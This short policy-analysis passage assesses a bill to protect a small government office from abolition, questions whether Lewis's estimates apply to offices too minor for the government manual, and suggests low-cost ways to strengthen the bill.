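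The bill might substantially reduce the risk of abolition, but Lewis's estimates may not apply to such a small office, because he excluded those too minor to be listed in the government's manual. Legislators could strengthen the bill cheaply by giving the director a fixed term, requiring public reports on set dates and lifting the limit on expert staff.
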